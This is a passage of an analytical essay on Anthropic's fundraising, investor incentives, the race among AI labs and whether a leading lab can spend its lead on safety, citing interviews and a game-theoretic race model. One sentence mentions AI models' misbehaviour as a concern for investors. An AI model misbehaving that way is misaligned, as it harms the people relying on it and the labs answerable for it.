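Jared Kaplan told Vox that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by the need to experiment on frontier models. But outside evaluators with the employee-like access that Amodei has since proposed could do some of this work without raising billions. Tallinn warned on Manifold that labs turn nearly all safety advances into better capabilities almost immediately. If he is right, even successful safety research speeds up the race a little.

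Few people dispute that frontier models are expensive, but the amount a lab needs depends on how close to the frontier it wants to be and how many customers it serves. Private investors are also not the only possible source of funding. Semafor's reporter argued that the US government should hire top AI researchers for its national laboratories, because the government has no profit motive. That was unlikely in 2021, and Anthropic's founders could hardly have waited for it.

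Raising capital depends less on forecasts than it seems to. Safe Superintelligence raised billions without a public forecast, although it needed far less than Anthropic. And a lab can predict large profits without predicting that its rivals will never catch up. Shortly before the Series C closed, Daniela Amodei told Vox that Anthropic "might not be the right company" for people who cared only about returns, and that it was very open about this when fundraising. Investors in that round could therefore have heard both that Anthropic might give up profits and that the leaders would soon be out of reach. The defence requires some forecast of returns, but nobody has shown that the round would have failed without the claim that rivals could not catch up.

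Even a careful leader would have a commercial reason to keep its lead rather than spend it on safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader spends its entire lead on safety because it gains nothing from winning by a wide margin. But a real company with a wide lead can charge more and sign up more customers, which may be what its investors paid for.

Anthropic's investors have little formal power to protect their investment, because the founders and the trust can outvote them and the company's public benefit status gives it some protection if they sue over lost profits. The company also warned in its draft prospectus that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term. But investors who object can sell, and a lower share price makes it harder for the company to raise more money and keep staff who are paid in shares. The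 seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their personal motive to hurry, but a higher share price would still increase the value of their gift.

Investors also have their own reasons to want caution. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question for them was how the models' misbehaviour affected labs' ability to scale. A fund such as BlackRock, which owns shares in most large companies, would lose far more in a disaster that damaged the whole economy than it could gain from Anthropic releasing a model two months sooner, so it might accept a delay more readily than an investor who owned little besides Anthropic. Shareholders did not punish the six-week delay in November 2026, but they have not yet had to choose between caution and a lead worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

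The leading lab may not have much of a lead to use up, since the typical leading model has stayed in first place for only about seven weeks. Shaping the rules looks more promising, because an agreement can give every lab more time. Armstrong and colleagues also suggested agreements that would let teams take more precautions than competition allows. A lab needs influence to bring about such an agreement, but it can have that influence from second place, and without having told investors that nobody would ever catch the leaders. Anthropic has long supported government oversight, but it declined to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Semafor that the company does not sign petitions as a matter of policy.
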